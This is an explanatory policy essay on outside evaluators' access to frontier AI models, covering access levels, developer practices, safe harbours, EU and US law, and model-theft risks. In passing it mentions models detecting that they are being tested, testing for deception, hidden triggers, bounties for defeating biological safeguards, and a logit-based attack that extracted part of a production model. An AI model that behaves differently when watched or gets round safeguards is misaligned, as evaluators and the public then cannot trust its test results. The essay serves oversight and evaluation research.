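An outsider with a customer account has black-box access and sees only the model's replies. Grey-box access also gives evaluators a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, or lets them retrain the model on their own examples. White-box access gives them full access to the model, including its internal activity while it produces an answer.

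Even partial access can save a lot of testing. If a model answers "yes" to a dangerous yes-or-no question once in 10,000 times, a black-box tester would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes". A grey-box tester, who can see the model's output probabilities, could read the 0.01% probability off one reply. This works less well for long answers, because a harmful answer can take many forms.

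### Three proposed levels

Evaluators also need information and time. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of model access, information and time for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Requests and replies, the model's written reasoning, versions from during training, a version that doesn't refuse, filters on or off | Retraining on the evaluator's data, next-word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | All internal activity, retraining towards a goal the evaluator sets, direct access to the filters |
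| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, safeguards and how well they work, brief statements about the company's own tests | How the company ran its own tests, settings and tools used in the product | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

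Even level 1 gives evaluators far more access than the Gender Shades researchers had as customers. It includes a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. With the ordinary version, an evaluator who gets no useful answer about a dangerous virus can't easily tell whether the model lacks the information or was trained to withhold it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 for minor updates, level 2 for significantly more capable models, and level 3 when, for example, a release decision depends on the result. In January 2026, they argued that developers could already offer level 2 safely. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose parameters the developer keeps private. Most evidence that those methods are useful therefore comes from models that anyone can download.

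More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who has all the training data but can otherwise see only the model's outputs will still find it hard to detect a hidden trigger. And an evaluator with only a week can't make much use of thousands of pages of internal test records.

### What developers have granted

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies using their published documents and survey answers. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The table combines the index's evidence up to 3 June 2026 with the institute's data from 2025. It shows the longest access and the fewest safeguards that each company reported for any evaluator before release. The one-week figure for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

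| Developer | 2025 model | Longest access | Safeguards removed | 2026 edition's model | Longest access | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2–3 weeks | Filters and refusal training | GPT-5.5 | 2–3 weeks | Filters and refusal training |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–5 weeks | Filters | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2–3 weeks | Filters |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Not stated |
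| xAI | Grok 4 | Over 5 weeks | Filters and refusal training | Grok 4.1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Not stated | Not stated | Muse Spark | Not stated | Filters and refusal training |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Filters and refusal training | GLM 5 | No outside tests | – |

Filters are separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies, whereas refusal training changes the model itself. Gemini could therefore still have refused requests when an evaluator tested it with the filters off. The 2026 edition found no public mention of outsiders testing DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral models before release.

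Neither OpenAI nor Google gave evaluators enough time to reach level 1 in the 2026 edition, because three weeks contain only 15 business days. Many evaluators get even less time. SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological filters off.

A short testing window can prevent an evaluator from giving a formal assessment. According to Anthropic, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. The blogger miclchen quotes Anthropic's account in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

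### Who picks the evaluators and controls publication

Developers choose which outside evaluators to invite, and often pay them. OpenAI and Google both say that payment never depends on the result. METR takes no payment but accepts free access and computing credit from the companies, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Developers also control much of what the public learns. OpenAI's evaluators can publish freely about tests they run on a released model, but need the company's approval to publish results of tests run before release. OpenAI and Google have the final say over what goes into the reports they publish with each model. Anthropic's evaluators can publish after the company reviews their text, and it may remove parts. A company has good reason to remove instructions for a cyberattack, but it could also use this power to remove an embarrassing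 result.

Invited evaluators therefore fall somewhere between outsiders and contractors, because they don't work for the developer but need its permission to test the next model. Replies to the forum post *Model access for third-parties* show how this dependence can affect what evaluators say. One commenter argued that METR had good reason not to disclose any special access, because disclosure would lead other organisations to pester the companies for the same. Another objected that safety organisations were making the companies' arguments for them.

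Timing limits what these tests can prevent, because a model can do damage before it goes on sale, as OpenAI's internal research model did at Hugging Face. OpenAI's outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5.5 after the company's staff had begun using it widely, whereas Meta's evaluators finished before its model was in wide internal use.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), get some information that private evaluators don't. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and its internal policy on biological content. The institutes share some of their findings only with the developer.

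Government evaluators also depend on the developer's cooperation and timetable. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but the British institute could not properly test the final version. The public had to rely on assurances from OpenAI and testers working for it that the fix had succeeded.

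A June 2026 executive order set up another route, in which developers can voluntarily show the US government certain models before anyone else outside the company sees them. The threshold for qualifying is classified, and RUSI, a British defence think tank, objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Most academics and journalists have the same access as any other customer. In 2025 OpenAI offered safety researchers up to $1,000 in free credit and Anthropic offered $1,000 or sometimes more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*. Both companies' standard usage policies still applied. The institute found only one outsider who had received employee-level access, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research.

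Usage policies typically forbid customers to seek instructions for weapons or to get around the model's protections, but a researcher testing those protections has to try. The company's software may not distinguish that researcher from a criminal, and may close the account.

Developers have banned even researchers with harmless aims. The artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. The company banned him, then banned him again after he opened a new account for the project, as he and the scientist Gary Marcus recounted in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024).

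In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to close their accounts. A university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance to stop criminals from claiming the same protection. Anyone who lost an account could appeal to an independent reviewer. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

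Some researchers also sought protection from copyright law. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Supporters requested one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which concluded that the main obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not have removed. The office accepted that the research was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

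Companies have since been more willing to reward certain discoveries than to offer researchers general protection. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new method that reliably defeats its biological safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar find in GPT-5.5. Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Google pays up to $20,000 and lets researchers decide when to publish, but expects advance notice. Meta promises a safe harbour, but its programme covers only privacy and security problems. xAI excludes the behaviour of its models from its programme.

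These programmes reward people who find a way past a safeguard, which is useful. But a study of whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men would not clearly fit any of them.

Models that anyone can download are the main exception. METR's list of evaluations up to September 2026 includes three done with no company involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. Researchers can examine the internals of such models, retrain them and publish without permission. They still don't get the training data, and their findings may not apply to closed models.

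### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act let the Commission's AI Office demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models. The office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and can request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

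The experts would work for the regulator. The Act does not let a university or newspaper demand access on its own initiative, though the Digital Services Act lets researchers do so.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Companies that sign must have independent outsiders assess their most capable models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. They must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, which may include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is long enough for most tests. Signatories can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission.

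The code has two large exceptions. A company can skip the outside assessment if its model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The word "appropriate" is also vague. Charnock and colleagues think level 1 is the minimum that would satisfy the code, but they acknowledge that others may disagree.

The code also contains a limited safe harbour for tests after release. Signatories agree not to take legal action against evaluators they give access to, if the evaluators follow rules on safety, users' data and disclosure. This doesn't protect an ordinary customer who tests without the company's approval.

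US state laws mostly require disclosure. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to summarise how far third parties were involved in evaluating a new model. A company could comply by reporting that no outsiders evaluated the model.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have access to people with expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor the materials reasonably needed for the audit and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

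The audits begin in January 2028. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These sums are small for companies of this size, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

The Illinois audit checks only whether a company follows its own published safety plan, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily. The developer also picks the auditor. The audit would still be a change from current practice. The 2026 index graded nine companies and found none that had hired outsiders to check the accuracy and quality of its own dangerous-capability tests.

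Congress could override these state laws. A House draft published in June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In return, it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

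Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. Supporters of a single federal law argue that different rules in each state are costly and confusing. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, makes this case for the libertarian Cato Institute. But a federal law that removed the Illinois audit without an equivalent replacement would leave evaluators with less access than they have been promised.

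### The argument for a legal duty

People who want the law to require access usually argue that companies can withdraw voluntary access, that black-box tests miss the causes of bad behaviour, and that developers shouldn't decide what outsiders test.

The index gives some support to the claim about withdrawal. Google's longest window fell from 3–5 weeks to 2–3 weeks. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4, but its published report on Grok 4.1 specified no outside testing. Z.ai worked with a Chinese government-affiliated academy on GLM-4.6 but commissioned no outside evaluator for GLM 5. These changes involve different models, and testing may have taken place without being reported. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also found the largest companies had weakened other voluntary safety commitments.

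Voluntary access has also grown in some cases. Meta reported much more in 2026 than in 2025, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an assessment for which companies gave METR deeper access than before. METR could draw a conclusion about the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Companies that fear a legal duty could point to this as proof that cooperation works. But it also shows how much access evaluators had lacked, and companies can still refuse next time.

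Black-box tests are not enough to establish the causes of a model's behaviour or find hidden faults. In Rotterdam, journalists could isolate the effect of a person's sex on a welfare fraud score because they had the model itself. Frontier models may also detect that they are being tested. In a proposal summarised by the blogger againstmoloch in *AI Radar #28*, Apollo and AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, want evaluators to be able to adjust how strongly a model registers that it may be in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. They also want evaluators to have access to raw reasoning, retraining and models with fewer safeguards.

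But outsiders can show that something is wrong without knowing the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru prompted companies to improve their software without seeing inside it. Nobody can yet fully explain the internal activity of a large model, so white-box access might add less than its supporters hope. The evidence is stronger for letting evaluators retrain a model and see its next-word probabilities, and both kinds of access belong to level 2.

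Who decides what to test is the hardest problem to solve voluntarily. A developer can invite biologists but nobody who studies addiction or suicide, and every published test will then be about biology. A legal duty solves this only if someone other than the developer chooses what to test. Under the EU Act, the AI Office would choose, but the Illinois law lets the developer choose the auditor and makes the developer's own plan the subject of the audit.

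A government agency that sets the agenda for testing might also neglect some harms, such as discrimination or harm to children. CAISI's mandate, for example, shifted towards national security in 2025. MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body with a mostly independent board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber and biological risks and deception. Each company would no longer choose its own evaluator, but the planned tests would also leave out most everyday harms.

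### Stolen models, misuse and trade secrets

The strongest objection to more access is that it could help someone steal a model. Frontier models cost a great deal to train, and a thief who copied the parameters could run the model without any safeguards. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone posted the full model on a file-sharing network.

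That leak happened because researchers received copies. An evaluator can do most grey-box and some white-box tests through an interface while the parameters stay on the developer's computers. This removes most of the risk of theft, but some risk to trade secrets remains.

Next-word probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. The last step of a standard language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a raw score for every word in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, but the scores can vary in only h independent directions. Someone who collects more than h complete sets of scores can count those directions to learn h, which indicates the model's size. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this idea to extract the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They could not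 recover the rest of the model this way, and companies can reduce the risk by returning fewer or less precise probabilities.

A dishonest evaluator could also misuse a helpful-only model, which would assist with a cyberattack as readily as with a test. Evaluators can cause damage by accident too, as in the Google break-ins, which happened while Irregular was running tests.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine how to give access without taking these risks. Their work for RUSI drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, and had Google's support. They matched seven kinds of access with risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. They found that permission to change a model's internals was the most dangerous kind and that sending requests was among the least dangerous. Requests still carry some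 risk because a rival can train a copy on a model's replies.

Hurel and colleagues make clear that the ratings are expert judgements, and most of their real-world examples did not involve evaluators. The ratings and examples therefore show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

Most of the proposed protections are familiar from other industries. Developers would vet evaluators, give them only the access their tests require and set their logins to expire automatically. For the most sensitive work, evaluators would use a secure enclave, protected hardware that lets them test the model without copying it. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report dangerous discoveries quickly, and could include a safe harbour for good-faith research.

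Hurel and colleagues also want developers, evaluators and governments to agree on common terms, possibly the three levels, and on what access each test needs. They would then share information about security incidents and revise the risk ratings as evidence accumulates. The proposals would make access safer but would not require any company to grant it.

Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers review evaluators' sessions and patterns of requests, which would help detect theft. This protection could weaken the tests, because the developer could see the questions and train its next model to answer them well. The EU code avoids this by requiring the evaluator's permission. A third party could also review the logs for signs of theft without passing on the questions.

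### Cost and competence

Twenty business days, or about four weeks, is a long time for companies that release new models every few months. The developer has to assign staff to help the evaluators, and may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues reply that standard terms would shorten negotiations and that a single contact person could coordinate each evaluation.

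They also argue that more access may be worth the cost, since companies often pay for assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence, because companies volunteer only as much access as suits them. A better argument is that the cost falls on few companies. The Illinois law, for example, applies only to large developers and requires an audit once a year instead of before every release. METR also prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to tests of one model at its launch, partly because periodic assessments can cover models used only internally.

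Unqualified auditors might leak secrets, or miss a serious fault and give the public false confidence. Both the EU code and the Illinois law require expertise, but few organisations have it. The 2026 index lists Apollo as a tester for OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Irregular and SecureBio as testers for both OpenAI and Meta. If a law suddenly required many more evaluations, companies might hire weaker auditors or, under the EU code, claim that they could find no qualified ones.

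These objections justify limits on who gets deep access and how, but not leaving every decision to developers. The case for a legal duty is strongest for the features of levels 1 and 2 that already have precedents: a version of the model without refusals, four weeks to test it, and retraining through a controlled interface. The duty would do more good if developers couldn't choose the evaluator on their own and could remove findings only for security reasons. A general requirement for white-box access is harder to justify until evaluators have tried it on closed models.

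A safe harbour for uninvited researchers would be easier to provide than any of these measures because it requires no new access. It would protect people who test the product that every customer can already use.

### Models that outsiders cannot buy

A safe harbour doesn't help outsiders test a model they can't use. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government's order against Fable 5 kept customers from using it until 1 July 2026, when Anthropic restored it worldwide. Anthropic still offered Mythos, the version without the public safeguards, only to organisations it trusted. The government also restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

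*Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety researchers should have the same models as the developers' own staff, mainly because outsiders also use AI to do their research and will fall behind if their models are older. It cites a forecast of a time when the best internal model would make software research 84 times faster, and a model three months older only 9 times faster. Insiders would then work about nine times as fast as outsiders using the older model, though the post says this probably overstates the gap for other kinds of research.

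Supporters add that most people doing good safety work will be outside whichever company is ahead when the work matters most. Even that company may restrict its best model to a few employees, so a precedent for wider access could help its own safety staff.

Several replies question parts of this. One asks how companies could keep increasing revenue without selling their best models. The post itself gives only about a 10% chance that mid-2026 models will be the last that almost anyone can buy. Another reply argues that studying a model, unlike using it, may require retraining it or looking inside, which ordinary staff access might not allow. Againstmoloch, who supports most of Apollo and AVERI's requests, calls full equality between internal and external evaluators "ambitious".

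Equal access would also give thieves more targets, since every organisation with access to a powerful unreleased model would have to protect its login details as carefully as the developer does. Developers could limit this risk by starting with a few evaluators. METR has said that before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it let METR test a version without the usual safeguards. But permission to evaluate a model may not cover other research. According to one reply, outsiders who want access to an unreleased model may now need the US government's approval as well as the developer's.
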